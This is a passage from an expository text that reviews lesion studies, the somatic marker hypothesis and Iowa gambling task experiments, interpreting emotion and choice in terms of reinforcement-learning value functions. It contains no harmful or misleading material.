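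A single fault in a value function can't easily explain both the hesitation and the investment. A flat value function, which assigns every option the same value, would explain the hesitation but not the investment, because the patient would have no reason to prefer a risky scheme to leaving his money in the bank.

A lower discount factor would explain the investment. Suppose the scheme brings an immediate pleasure worth 0.3 and a loss worth 1 ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the loss counts for 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the scheme is worth about −0.05 and he should decline. With γ = 0.8, the loss counts for only about 0.11, so the scheme is worth about 0.19 and he should accept. But a lower discount factor would not slow down a choice between two pairs of socks, since both would be useful at the same time.

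Elliot may also have lost the sense of when further deliberation isn't worth the time. Most people who can't decide between two similar options soon pick one rather than keep comparing them. At work, Elliot could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance. Damasio remarks that Elliot was, in a way, doing this step too well, to the detriment of the job as a whole. If a value function is involved here, it compares the value of thinking further with the value of acting.

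### Gage and other single cases

Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848. Writers often cite him as the original patient of this kind, but the evidence about him is thin. His doctor, John Harlow, first wrote mainly about his physical recovery, though he noted that Gage would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles. Henry Bigelow of Harvard then examined Gage and declared him "quite recovered" in body and mind. Loring and Meador report that of 14 citations of the case in American medical journals before 1868, 11 followed Bigelow and none described changed behaviour. Harlow did not publish the familiar account of a fitful, profane man who kept dropping his plans until 1868, years after Gage died.

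Gage's case is especially weak evidence about emotion. Damasio thinks Gage's feelings were probably impaired, but concedes that the record is not enough to be certain. He infers from the swearing that Gage no longer felt embarrassment. Harlow's description sounds more like a short temper than an absence of feeling.

K.M., a patient whom Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield described in 1940, is a counterexample. He fractured his skull at 16 and developed severe epilepsy, poor judgement and violent moods. When K.M. was 27, Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes. After the operation, K.M. became considerate and popular, joined the army, and managed his money without much difficulty. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, though a change in the form of the test may explain part of the rise. Loring and Meador suggest that the scarred, seizure-prone tissue had been disrupting the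 healthy tissue around it. Damasio mentions K.M. but describes only his decline after the accident.

K.M. may have kept enough of his ventromedial cortex to choose well, since the third of his frontal-lobe mass that he lost could have come from various parts of the lobes. His recovery still complicates the usual inference that a patient's symptoms come from the missing tissue, because they may also come from abnormal tissue that remains.

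Two adults who suffered frontal damage as infants had worse problems than E.V.R. The woman was run over by a car at 15 months, and the man had a tumour removed at three months. From the age of three the woman did not respond normally to punishment. As adults, both stole, attacked other people and neglected their children. Both still had emotions, but hers changed quickly and often didn't suit the situation, and he was usually flat but had explosive bursts of anger.

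Unlike E.V.R., the two patients with early damage could not give sensible answers to questions about social situations. Loring and Meador explain that these patients had presumably never acquired the knowledge. E.V.R. had spent decades learning how to behave before his tumour, and he kept what he had learned. If the damaged region helps people learn from reward and punishment, early damage should do more harm than late damage, as it did here. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only two patients and one had damage on the right side alone.

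The case of a man called Roger shows that emotion can survive extensive brain damage. In 1980, when he was 28, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed much of his limbic system, a loosely defined set of regions that older theories treated as the seat of emotion. He lost the amygdala, the insula and much of the underside of the frontal lobes on both sides. His intelligence is normal, but he has almost no memory of anything since then. His family says that he is always happy, more so than before the illness, and he loves puns. On a questionnaire he scored normally for positive feeling and low for negative feeling. His case casts doubt on Sutskever's description of damage that "took out" a man's emotional processing, as if it were a single component. It is weaker evidence about decision-making, because his amnesia alone would prevent him from living independently.

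### Patients whose preferences don't hold still

Damasio reports that all twelve patients he had studied with damage similar to Elliot's combined poor decisions with flat emotion. This rules out the possibility that Elliot was just unusual, but it leaves open whether one problem causes the other. A lesion that covers two neighbouring systems would also produce both problems every time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need patients with only one of the two problems.

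*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews later studies that measured choice more directly. In one of these, Fellows and Farah (2007) studied ten patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, seven from aneurysms and three from strokes. The patients stated simple preferences between pairs of famous people, foods or colours, and had trouble keeping those preferences consistent. The task did not require them to predict anything, take a risk or learn from a loss, so the result suggests that the damage affects valuation itself, and not only plans for the distant future.

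In 2011 Camille and colleagues tested whether patients' choices formed a consistent ranking. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a plum should also prefer the apple to the plum, if each fruit has a fixed value for them and they always pick the one with the higher value. Patients with ventromedial damage broke this rule more than the comparison groups did.

Occasional circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) are normal if value estimates fluctuate. Three fruits make three pairs with two options each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choice, of which two are circular. A patient who had no values left and chose at random would therefore still look consistent in three sets out of four, on average, so researchers need many sets to tell a noisy ranking from a missing one.

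Inconsistent choices could also come from shifts of attention rather than fluctuating values. A person might choose the apple over the pear because it is crisper, the pear over the plum because it is cheaper, and the plum over the apple because of its colour. Each choice makes sense by itself, but the three are inconsistent because the person attended to a different feature each time. Healthy people do this too, and damage that weakens attention could make it more common.

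In another experiment by Camille and colleagues, patients had trouble telling a winning deck of cards from a losing one, but they could tell which of two hand movements paid better. In reinforcement learning terms, they had lost the values of some things and kept the values of some actions, which suggests that the damaged region does not support every kind of value. If so, the human value function has parts that an injury can damage separately.

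A 2017 experiment by Reber and colleagues comes closest to testing Rolls's theory. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing foods after they had eaten their fill of them, whereas the comparison groups did not. Unlike the salt-deprived rats, the patients seem to have failed to recalculate value when their needs changed. The result agrees with Rolls's prediction about choices that depend on an outcome's current value, but it doesn't establish that the missing step is a feeling, because an unfelt value signal could serve the same function.

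Frontal-lobe damage also impairs learning. Patients are slow to change their choices when the rewarded and unrewarded options switch. Tsuchida and colleagues found in 2010 that patients also had difficulty initially learning which of two decks won more often. Many patients also keep choosing losing decks in the Iowa gambling task.

### Damage to thinking

Elliot's scores suggested that thinking was intact in these patients, but the results of group studies are more mixed. In 2017, Peters and colleagues asked patients to solve open-ended problems, such as what to do about an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. The patients came up with fewer workable options than the comparison groups, whereas Elliot had no such trouble in Saver's tests. When Fellows had patients search for an apartment, they took longer than healthy people and still produced fewer feasible solutions.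 This is some of the best group evidence for slowness, but part of the patients' difficulty was in finding good options, before they had to choose between them.

Patients also have trouble imagining the future. The future events they describe are closer to the present than those other people describe, and they find it harder to construct imaginary scenes. They also discount delayed rewards more steeply, which fits the change in γ that would explain Elliot's investment.

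Poor imagination could also explain part of the lost emotion. If fear comes from imagining a loss, as Broekens holds, someone who can't picture bankruptcy will not be afraid of it, even if their capacity for fear is intact. Thought would then come before feeling, the reverse of the order that Sutskever's story suggests. This explanation doesn't fit Elliot well, since he was good at describing consequences, but it may still apply to other patients.

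Some of the trouble may be social. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, 9 with damage higher up on the side of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the volunteers at reading emotion from nonverbal expression. Someone who misreads faces may well trust the wrong business partner. But Elliot's friends had warned him in words, so misreading faces can't fully explain his bankruptcy.

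Elliot's lesion was also wider than the name "ventromedial" implies. The damage on the right had destroyed the white matter, the nerve fibers beneath the cortex, and stopped a large part of the right frontal cortex from working. Even in group studies, the ventromedial region has no sharp borders, and the damage in any two patients overlaps only partly. A cleaner case, in which a small lesion removes feeling but spares every kind of thinking, may not exist.

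### How much emotion is lost

Many patients with frontal-lobe damage have blunted feelings, but the typical changes also include irritability and a low tolerance for frustration. A patient who loses his temper in a supermarket queue still has an emotional reaction. In a value-function account, this would be a reaction to a prediction error, which suggests that some of the underlying mechanism still works.

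Researchers who asked patients about their feelings got conflicting results. Hornak and colleagues reported in 1996 that patients' negative feelings had sharply decreased. In 2011 Gillihan and colleagues found that patients responded normally when experimenters tried to put them in different moods, and that their general disposition was more negative than other people's. Another study found that Vietnam veterans with ventromedial damage had lower rates of depression. If mood is the value estimate, as Broekens tentatively suggests, it is hard to find a single explanation of how the damage affects that estimate that fits all these findings.

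Studies of regret also disagree, perhaps because the patients had damage in different places. Camille and colleagues (2004) let patients choose between two gambles and then showed them that the other one would have paid more. The patients reported less regret than healthy people. Levens and colleagues (2014) found normal regret in patients with ventromedial damage and reduced regret in patients with damage further to the side. Schneider and Koenigs point out that some of Camille's patients had damage extending into that outer area. Some patients with ventromedial damage may therefore have normal feelings about losses. If those patients also chose inconsistently, they would be strong evidence that valuation can be impaired while feelings remain normal.

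As a trainee in Portugal, Damasio saw a man with agonising facial pain who was about to have a prefrontal leucotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes. Two days later the man was cheerfully playing cards. "Oh, the pains are the same, but I feel fine now," he said. Damasio takes this to mean that the man still had the sensation but no longer suffered from it. If so, the sensation of pain is not itself the punishment, and the surgery removed whatever made the sensation bad.

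Antoine Bechara and Damasio proposed in 2005 that the ventromedial region matters much more for emotions about what may happen than for emotions about what has just happened. A patient would be upset after losing money but would not dread the loss beforehand. This would reconcile some of the conflicting results, since feelings would appear normal when measured after a loss and missing when measured before it. It would also fit the view of emotions as value better than the view of emotions as reward, because the missing emotion comes before the outcome.

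## The somatic-marker hypothesis and the Iowa gambling task

The suggestion that patients like E.V.R. still mind losing money but no longer dread it is part of a broader theory that Damasio calls the somatic marker hypothesis. *Somatic* means "of the body". He proposes that past outcomes leave people with bodily reactions to similar situations, and that these reactions steer later choices. If he is right, the brain learns something like a value estimate and expresses it through the body. Researchers have tested the idea mainly with a card game, the Iowa gambling task, which patients with ventromedial damage usually play badly.

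### From an outcome to a bias

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes how emotions become linked to kinds of situations. Suppose a man invests in a friend's scheme and loses his money. The loss produces an emotion, which for Damasio consists mainly of changes in the heart, gut, muscles and hormones. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex then stores only the link between this kind of situation and this kind of body state. Other regions hold the facts, and the body can produce the state again when needed.

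Years later another friend proposes a scheme. The man recalls what he could do and what might follow. At about the same time, the stored link activates regions such as the amygdala, which bring back roughly the old body state. This can happen in two ways. In the "body loop", the body really changes, and nerves report the change to the somatosensory cortices, the areas of the brain that map the body. In the "as if body loop", the brain signals those areas directly, producing the same pattern there without changing the body. Damasio thinks the body loop evolved first, but that people may now use it less often than the "as if" loop.

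The revived state marks the imagined outcome as good or bad. It works as an alarm or an incentive if the man notices it, and can influence his choice even if he doesn't, for example through chemical messengers such as dopamine. The marker eliminates some options and favours others, which leaves few enough for him to compare by reasoning. Damasio believes that markers also strengthen attention and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time.

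Damasio argues that without markers, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to reason through each one. This is slow and error-prone, as when Elliot spent an afternoon deciding how to sort documents. Damasio calls random and impulsive choice "a related pattern". That covers Elliot's rash investment too, but it gives no way to predict when a patient will hesitate and when he will act impulsively.

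### How a marker differs from a value estimate

Like a learned value, a somatic marker comes from experience, attaches to a situation or an option, and is available before the outcome. It also takes part in the choice itself. The patients' trouble with small decisions suggests that a human value function must do the same.

Damasio gives no learning equation. He doesn't specify how much one bad outcome should change a marker, or what marker should result from nine good outcomes and one very bad one. His account has no discount factor. It also has no prediction error, so it is unclear whether a fully expected loss would strengthen a marker or leave it unchanged.

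Markers and value estimates also differ in how they account for future reward. A value estimate already includes the reward to come, so a learner that reaches the bad position in the three-step task only has to look up the number 0.2. A marker can attach to an imagined outcome, including a distant one, so a person in the same position might have to imagine the failed run before feeling bad about it. In that case, the person looks ahead by imagining the outcome, and the marker only evaluates it. Markers that strengthen attention and memory fit the modulator reading instead. The hypothesis therefore contains both Sutskever's first answer and his weaker restatement.

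Later researchers have tried to connect body states to an explicit learning rule. Sun, Ueno and Narumoto (2022), in *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, cite a model by Keramati and Gutkin in which animals learn to prefer actions that bring the body closer to its ideal state, as in the earlier salt example. The model would need a further step to explain why losing play money should matter.

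### Four decks of cards

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the card game in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994) because patients like E.V.R. did well on existing laboratory tests. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks, aiming to make as much profit as possible. The game stops after 100 draws, but the player doesn't know this in advance. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

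| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Players can't keep exact track of each deck's net result. Even healthy people with superior memory and IQ couldn't do it when researchers asked them to think aloud and keep track of the penalties. Players have to develop a rough sense of which decks are good, which is also what a value estimate provides.

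Bechara and colleagues describe their patients as insensitive to the future, but the game tests this only in a limited sense. A card's penalty arrives together with its pay, and drawing from one deck does not change what the others will pay. A learner that counts only the next reward (a discount factor of 0) could play well once it knew that decks A and B lose $25 a card on average and that C and D gain $25. A low discount factor, which would explain Elliot's investment, therefore can't explain poor play here. The hard part is estimating each deck's average from mixed results. The game hardly involves the problem Sutskever described, in which the score arrives a thousand steps after the mistake.

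### How patients and healthy people played

The 1994 experiment compared E.V.R. and six similar patients with 44 healthy people. Both groups began by trying all the decks and tended to go back to A and B, which pay more per card. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D and returned to the bad decks only occasionally. The patients tried C and D too, but then drew more and more from A and B. According to Damasio, they lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

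Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, although several of them had memory problems, so brain damage in general does not explain the result. The impaired patients did not improve when Bechara and colleagues tested them again after a month, a day after that, and six months later, whereas healthy players did.

The researchers selected patients who had both ventromedial damage and a history of poor decisions. The results show that the game can detect such patients' difficulties, but they don't show how often the damage causes those difficulties.

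The patients might have been unusually attracted to gains or indifferent to losses. To check, the researchers reversed the schedule so that the penalties were immediate and the larger rewards came later. The patients again chose according to the immediate result, this time by avoiding the penalties, which counts against both explanations. In the original game they also avoided a deck for a while after a large loss, as healthy people did, but they soon went back to it. Losses affected them, but the effect wore off too quickly or carried too little weight in later choices.

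### Working memory

Damasio had wondered whether Elliot's sense of his options changed too quickly for him to hold it in mind. *Dissociation Of Working Memory from Decision Making within the Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1998) tested this in 21 healthy people, nine patients with ventromedial damage and ten with damage higher up in the frontal lobes. In the memory tests, cards appeared on a screen for two seconds, then vanished for up to a minute. During the wait, the participants read sentences aloud so they could not rehearse what they had seen. They then had to pick the right cards from a new display.

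All nine patients with ventromedial damage did badly in the gambling task. Four of them had normal working memory, so poor working memory is not necessary for poor play. The other five had impaired working memory, and their damage reached further back in the brain. Patients with damage to the right upper side of the frontal lobes had poor working memory, but their gambling scores were still normal, though at the low end.

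Explicit knowledge of the decks could still contribute to players' choices. *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task* points out a tension in the Iowa group's position. If this knowledge matters little, working memory shouldn't matter much either, yet the group accepts that poor working memory can harm decisions. A player who has to remember what four decks have paid may need both explicit knowledge and working memory.

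### Deck B as value learning

A simple value learner shows how someone could return to a bad deck without any emotional deficit. Suppose its estimate for deck B starts at 0 and its step size (psychologists usually call this the learning rate) is 0.1. After each card, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards that card's net result. The first card pays 100, so the estimate rises to 10. A second win of 100 raises it to 19, and after eight wins in a row it is about 57.

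The ninth card pays 100 and costs 1,250, for a net of −1,150. The prediction error is −1,150 − 57 = −1,207, and adding a tenth of that to the estimate lowers it to about −64. Five more wins would raise it to about 3, and the deck would look worth playing again.

The actual deck supplies only four wins before the next penalty. Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, print the full order of 40 cards, in which deck B's penalties fall at cards 9, 14, 21 and 32. Someone who kept drawing from it would see these results:

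| Cards from deck B | Results | Estimate afterwards | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Eight wins | 57 | +$800 |
| 9 | Penalty | −64 | −$350 |
| 10–13 | Four wins | −7 | +$50 |
| 14 | Penalty | −122 | −$1,100 |
| 15–20 | Six wins | −18 | −$500 |
| 21 | Penalty | −131 | −$1,650 |
| 22–31 | Ten wins | 19 | −$650 |

The estimate almost recovers after the first penalty and becomes positive after the third, although the deck has lost a net $650 by then. A learner that gives recent cards more weight recovers faster. With a step size of 0.3, the first penalty takes the estimate from 94 to −279, but four wins bring it back to 9. Even perfect memory would not protect a player at first, because the first 13 cards from deck B make a net profit of $50.

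The calculation assumes that the learner keeps drawing from deck B. A learner that always picked the deck with the highest estimate would leave deck B after the ninth card and never see the later wins. It would return only if it sometimes chose at random or if its estimates for unused decks shrank toward zero. For example, an estimate of −64 that shrank by a tenth with every draw from another deck would be about −30 after seven draws.

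Returning to deck B is therefore weak evidence that a marker is missing, because strong weighting of recent cards and some randomness are enough to produce it. Damasio could reply that the marker is itself the estimate, and that brain damage makes it change too quickly. The calculation can't rule this out, because it describes only how the estimate changes, not whether anyone feels it.

### Reversal learning

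The bad decks open with a run of wins (Deck B pays out on each of its first eight cards), so players learn to prefer them and later have to reverse that preference. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) suspected that patients with ventromedial damage have trouble with this reversal, not with weighing risks. The patients did badly with the original card order. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer opened with a run of wins, the patients played about as well as healthy people.

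The value learner shows why the order of the cards matters. If deck B opened with its ninth card, the learner's estimate would be −115 after one draw and still negative ten cards later, so the player would have no early liking for the deck to overcome.

Fellows and Farah concluded that poor reversal learning largely explains the ventromedial patients' scores. Patients with damage on the upper side of the frontal lobes also played badly, which conflicts with the near-normal gambling scores in the 1998 study. Poor reversal learning did not explain these patients' scores, which suggests that people can fail the same game for different reasons.

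Damasio had considered a similar explanation, in which patients can't suppress a response that used to pay. He doubted that this could be the only cause, because the game lasts so long and players know so much. The repeat tests give him some support, because someone who is only slow to change should start a second session already wary of the bad decks, yet E.V.R. and the others did not improve. E.V.R.'s excellent card-sorting score is less relevant, because a person can adopt a new sorting rule without lowering their opinion of something that used to pay well.

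The two explanations may also overlap, since reversing a preference requires lowering one option's value and raising another's. Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, describes the damage as affecting value-based learning. Her experiment with Farah therefore counts more against a special role for bodily emotion than against the idea that these patients have a faulty value function.

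### How often losses occur

A second objection comes from the way healthy people play. Researchers usually score the game as the number of cards taken from decks C and D minus the number taken from A and B. Someone who takes 15 cards from A, 30 from B, 25 from C and 30 from D scores +10, which looks like good play even though B ties with D as their most-chosen deck.

Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2007), in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, separated the decks to reveal such preferences. One group of 24 healthy adults played with two copies of A and two of C, and another 24 with two copies of B and two of D. Everyone played two rounds of 100 draws. The first group learned to prefer C, and 20 of the 24 made a profit in the first round and 21 in the second. The second group drew equally often from B and D throughout. Only three made a profit in the first round and seven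 in the second, although players in this group incurred the $1,250 penalty an average of about eight times each.

Lin and colleagues think players respond more to how often they win or lose than to the amounts. Players win on nine in ten cards from decks B and D. Deck C seems to produce losses as often as deck A, but its early $50 penalties exactly cancel what those cards pay. In a follow-up, Chiu and Lin raised the stakes so that C's penalties became net losses, without changing each deck's total. The 48 students who played this version chose C no more often than A, and preferred both B and D.

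A value learner could produce these results if its reward were +1 for any win, 0 for breaking even and −1 for any loss. Decks B and D would then average 0.8 a card, C 0.5 and A 0, which matches the preferences in Lin's experiment. Raising the stakes would lower C to 0, level with A. Healthy people may therefore estimate values quite well but use a crude measure of reward that ignores the size of a loss. This rule doesn't explain why healthy players in the 1994 study moved towards C and away from B.

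The number of draws from deck B differs widely between studies. *Mirrored Prominent Deck B Phenomenon* estimates that healthy players drew from deck B about 17 times in the 1994 experiment, whereas players in a 2007 study that Bechara co-authored drew from it about 31 times. *The Prominent Deck B Phenomenon in Schizophrenia* lists six studies in which healthy comparison groups also preferred deck B.

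These results fit the somatic marker hypothesis poorly, since a loss of $1,250 should leave the strongest warning. Players could have such a warning and override it, but then the marker would have little influence on their choices. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Stocco, Fum and Napoli, 2009) proposes that two processes compete. One takes mental effort and tracks each deck's long-term payoff, while the other is automatic and responds mainly to the frequency and size of losses. Healthy people could then play very differently depending on which process dominates.

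### Fitting equations to the players' choices

Two players can draw equally often from the bad decks for different reasons. One may ignore losses, another may forget them, and a third may choose almost at random. Yechiam, Busemeyer and colleagues (2004), in *Using Cognitive Models to Map Relations between Neuropsychological Disorders and Human Decision*, used a learning model to separate these possibilities. It supplies the kind of equation that Damasio's account lacks. The result v of each card is

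v = W × win − (1 − W) × loss,

where W is the attention paid to gains, from 0 to 1. The player then updates the estimate E for that deck:

new E = old E + φ × (v − old E).

The expression in brackets is a prediction error, and φ (phi) is the step size. At φ = 1, the estimate equals the last result from that deck. The probability of choosing a deck is e^(θE) divided by the sum of e^(θE) over all four decks. A high θ (theta) makes the player choose the deck with the highest estimate almost every time, and θ = 0 makes the choice random. On draw t, θ = (t/10)^c, so on the hundredth draw θ is 10 if c is 1 and 0.1 if c is −1.

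Under the equation for v, a person could learn perfectly and have a sound value function, yet still prefer the bad decks because their reward gives unusual weight to wins. Over ten cards, A and B each bring wins of 1,000 and losses of 1,250, while C and D each bring wins of 500 and losses of 250. The bad decks look better when 1,000W − 1,250(1 − W) is greater than 500W − 250(1 − W), which happens whenever W, the weight on wins, is above two-thirds.

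Yechiam and colleagues estimated W, φ and c for each person in ten studies and compared each clinical group with matched controls. Ventromedial patients differed mainly in φ, giving more weight to recent cards, and they also chose more erratically. This pattern agrees with the deck B calculation, in which a larger step size makes a bad deck look good again sooner. Long-term cocaine users paid more attention to gains, and people with Parkinson's disease paid more attention to losses.

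Patients with damage to the right somatosensory and insular cortex, which map the body, provide a more direct test of Damasio's theory. They reported much weaker feelings about winning and losing than other people, and they played badly. In the model, they attended strongly to losses but chose very erratically. Yechiam and colleagues suggest that such patients may never learn to win because they don't care about winning. These findings support a role for feeling, although the damage could have disrupted choice in some other way.

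If the ventromedial patients' main problem is learning, they should choose well when no learning is necessary. Yechiam and colleagues cite work by Leland and Grafman in which the difference between patients and healthy people disappeared when participants received full descriptions of the options. Yet patients with similar damage had inconsistent preferences among foods and colours, which required no new learning. The damage may affect both learning and choosing, or the patients may have differed between studies.

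The model's accuracy is also in doubt. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, review a comparison in which a simpler rule, staying with a deck after a win and leaving it after a loss, fitted the data better. The rule did about as well as another learning model in which the estimates for all decks fade with time. Neither learning model accurately predicted how often people switch decks or how they respond to the frequency of losses. A patient who switches after every loss might therefore appear to have a high φ without keeping a running estimate.

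The same review reports that in 13 of 17 studies, players chose deck B as often as deck D. It also describes a study in which autistic people switched decks 13.5 per cent more than a comparison group but drew about as many bad cards, so a total score would not have shown the difference in switching.

### Brain potentials during the game

On each draw, a player judges the decks, chooses one and reacts to the result. To separate these stages, researchers record event-related potentials, small voltage changes at the scalp that track brain activity to within a fraction of a second. Many use a modified game in which the computer offers one deck at a time and the player plays or passes.

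Latibeaudiere and colleagues review an experiment with 26 people in which a negative brain voltage just before the response was larger when players passed on a card than when they played it, especially with the bad decks. A somatic marker and a value estimate would both require some brain signal that distinguishes bad options before the outcome. However, the voltage might differ only because refusing a card takes more effort than accepting one.

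Signals after the outcome are less consistent. The feedback-related negativity, a dip in voltage shortly after the player sees the result, was larger after losses in some groups of healthy players and larger after wins in others. In one study of 34 people, the dip was larger after losses in those with high mental flexibility and larger after wins in those with low flexibility. The nine experiments in the review's table had 22 to 57 participants each, so chance may explain some of these contradictions.

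## Body signals before a choice: measuring them and losing them

If a somatic marker steers a player away from a bad deck, some change in the body should appear before the player turns the next card. Most researchers look for this change in the skin. Emotional arousal makes the sweat glands in the palms and fingers more active, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Researchers attach two electrodes to the player's fingers and record each brief rise in conductance, known as a skin conductance response.

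The measurement is useful because people can't easily fake the response and it doesn't depend on what they say they feel. But the response is slow, starting a second or more after its cause. It also rises with both pleasant excitement and dread, so it indicates how strong a reaction is but not whether it is good or bad.

### The missing warning

Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1996), in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, recorded skin conductance in seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people while they played the card game. Both groups responded after they won or lost money. After a number of draws, the healthy players also began to respond before drawing, while they considered which deck to pick. None of the patients did, so they lacked a reaction at the point where a value estimate would have to influence the choice.

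A year later, the same group tested ten healthy people and six patients to find out whether this early response depends on knowing which decks are bad (*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, 1997). The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. They used the answers to divide each person's game into periods. On average, players had a hunch about the decks from around the 50th card and could explain which were good and bad from around the 80th.

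Bechara's group reported that before healthy players had even a hunch about the decks, they had begun to avoid the bad ones and to respond more strongly when about to draw from them. Three of the ten could never explain the game but still played well. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them, and never developed the response before drawing. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide healthy people's choices before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without them. If they were right, people can act on an estimate of value before they can put it into words.

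### What players knew

This conclusion depends on the players' answers revealing everything they knew. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) doubted this, since a player might leave out a tentative suspicion or simply not be talkative. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play with the original two questions and another 20 with much more detailed ones. The second group rated each deck and named the one they would choose if they had to stay with it for the rest of the game. They also estimated each deck's average result, what it paid, how many losses it would bring in ten draws and how large they would be.

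The researchers used these estimates to calculate what each player should expect from a deck. Someone who says that deck B pays $100 a card and brings one loss of $1,250 in ten draws should expect 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −$25 a card. Because the decks that lose money in the long run are ahead early in the game, Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. They counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far.

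Most players could already identify a good deck at the first round of questions, after 20 cards. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, and almost everyone who chose well could give estimates that justified the choice. One player chose well several times when her numerical estimates didn't support the choice, but her verbal description of the decks did. The students who answered the original questions reproduced the significant results from 1997, so the difference in apparent knowledge came from the questions.

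Maia and McClelland argued that the behaviour can be explained without assuming an unconscious bodily signal. They did not claim to have shown that conscious knowledge caused the choices, since a player might choose on some other basis and work out an explanation only when asked. They also pointed out that the 1997 evidence for good choices before any hunch was not statistically significant.

One weakness of their test was that players passed if they rated one of the two best decks highest, even if they wrongly rated deck B second. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) counted the draws from each deck separately in the original data. On average, players drew from deck B 27 times with the original questions and 22 times with the detailed ones, but only about 14 times from deck A in both groups. Neither an unconscious warning nor good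 conscious knowledge easily explains why they kept returning to one losing deck while avoiding the other.

### The Iowa group's reply

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory had never depended on players being ignorant. Its central claim is that emotional signals, conscious or not, help people think and choose. They had developed it before the card game, from patients who knew what to do but didn't do it. They also saw the students' behaviour as support for the theory. In their view, the students knew more than their choices showed, which suggests that something has to connect knowledge with action.

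Maia and McClelland (2005) explained the students' behavior more simply. A player who isn't yet sure which deck is best should sometimes try the others to learn more about them. Reinforcement learning programs do the same without a bodily signal.

The two groups also disagreed about timing. Bechara's group argued that the skin responses began when players had at most minimal knowledge. Maia and McClelland went back to their data and found that, on every measure they used, at least 80% of their players knew by the 50th card that the $50 decks were the good ones. They added that there was no statistically significant evidence that, earlier in the game, responses were stronger before choices from the $100 decks. Knowledge could therefore have come first and produced the response.

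Bechara's group reasonably objected that if knowledge produces the sweat response, the patients who understood the game should have shown it too. Maia and McClelland had suggested in their first paper that the brain damage might have cut the connections from knowledge to both choice and the sweat glands. This is possible, but the patients' results alone can't distinguish it from Damasio's explanation that losing the bodily signal causes the bad choices.

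The difference between healthy players and patients still holds after this exchange. The stronger claim, that the body responds to a bad deck before the player knows anything about it, is not well supported. An emotional signal may still help people act on what they know, but this weaker claim is harder to test because it could be true however much they consciously know.

### Risk or badness

The bad decks are also the most unpredictable, so the response before drawing from one may be a reaction to uncertainty rather than to an expected loss. Results from deck B have a standard deviation of $375 a card, compared with $75 for deck D. For deck A it is about $135, compared with about $25 for deck C.

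In 2002, Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks, rather than the bad ones, had the most variable results. Players now had stronger bodily responses before drawing from the good decks, even though they also chose those decks more often. Damasio and his colleagues answered that the response may have been a negative marker in the original game and a positive one in the new version. Maia and McClelland noted that some further bodily signal would then have to distinguish good from bad, and that nobody had identified one.

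A value estimate needs a sign as well as a size, because a learner that knew only the size could not tell a deck worth +25 from one worth −25. Skin conductance could at most reflect how much is at stake, which fits the view of emotion as a modulator better than the view that emotion is the value estimate.

### The pooled evidence

Most of these experiments were small. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 healthy participants in total, and pooled 15 of them to test whether people with a stronger anticipatory response play better. In 14 of the 15, the measure was how much more a player responded before bad decks than before good ones.

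The pooled correlation was r = .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .17 to .27. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that the response accounts for, which is about 5% (0.22² ≈ 0.05). If players' scores (good cards minus bad cards) have a standard deviation of 20, a player whose response is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.22 × 20 = 4.4 points above average, or about two more good cards in 100.

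That relationship is real but small, and it doesn't show that the response improves play. In one experiment by Hinson and colleagues, 70 students developed the anticipatory response only after they were already playing well. Fernie and Tunney found that players learned to choose well, and could explain the game after about 40 cards, even though their skin conductance didn't differ between good and bad decks. Suzuki and colleagues found no correlation between anticipatory responses and performance in 40 students, and concluded that the reaction after a card matters more. If so, the bodily response would be more like a reward or a prediction error, which helps a person learn, than a value estimate, which helps them choose.

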